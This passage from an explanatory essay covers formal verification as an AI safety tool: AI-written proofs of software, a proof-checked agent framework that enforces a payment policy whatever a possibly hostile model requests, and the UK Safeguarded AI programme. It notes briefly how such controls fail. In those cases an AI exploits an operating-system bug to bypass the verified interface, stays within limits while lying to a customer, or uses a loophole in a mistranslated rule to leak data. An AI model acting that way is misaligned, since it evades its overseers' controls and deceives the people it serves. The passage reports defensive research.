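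How convincing the replies are depends on the application. The essay recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but notes that they are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience, and cites research in which the model's error can be measured. If agents measure that error only in places they have visited, they need another assumption to extend the measurement to new places.

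### Proofs written by AI

Formally verifying ordinary software has become much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that such verification had been too expensive for almost everyone.

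According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Each proof shows that the program won't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Tests on nearby inputs could never support that conclusion because, as Parnas argued, software is not continuous. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that automated testing with random inputs had missed.

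These proofs are about conventional programs, but a conventional program can limit what an AI does if every action has to pass through it. Moon and Varshney applied this idea to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. They modeled the AI as a source of arbitrary actions and used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the framework follows its safety policy whatever actions the AI requests and in whatever order. If the policy were the earlier daily limit of $5,000, the framework would never send a payment that took the day's total over that amount. The proof would still hold if a developer replaced the model with a far more capable or secretly hostile one.

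The proof assumes that every external effect passes through the verified interface. An AI that exploits a bug in the operating system can bypass that interface, and Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend adding a conventional sandbox underneath. People also have to trust the policy, the match between modelled and real effects, and Dafny itself. The proof also doesn't cover what the AI writes, so an agent can stay within every payment limit and still lie to the customer.

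As proofs get easier to produce, more depends on what they prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification company in *The proof is in the spec*, say the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Having AI write the specifications doesn't yet solve this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal logic are usually well-formed but often have the wrong meaning. For example, a rule against emailing customer data to outsiders might be translated into one that covers only attachments, and a verified agent could then paste the data into the message.

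A British government programme based on the guaranteed safe AI proposal has changed its plans for similar reasons. In 2024, its aims included building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers. In the May 2026 revision, *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. AI has also progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training models to tools for AI-written proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proof work, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and the assumptions around them.
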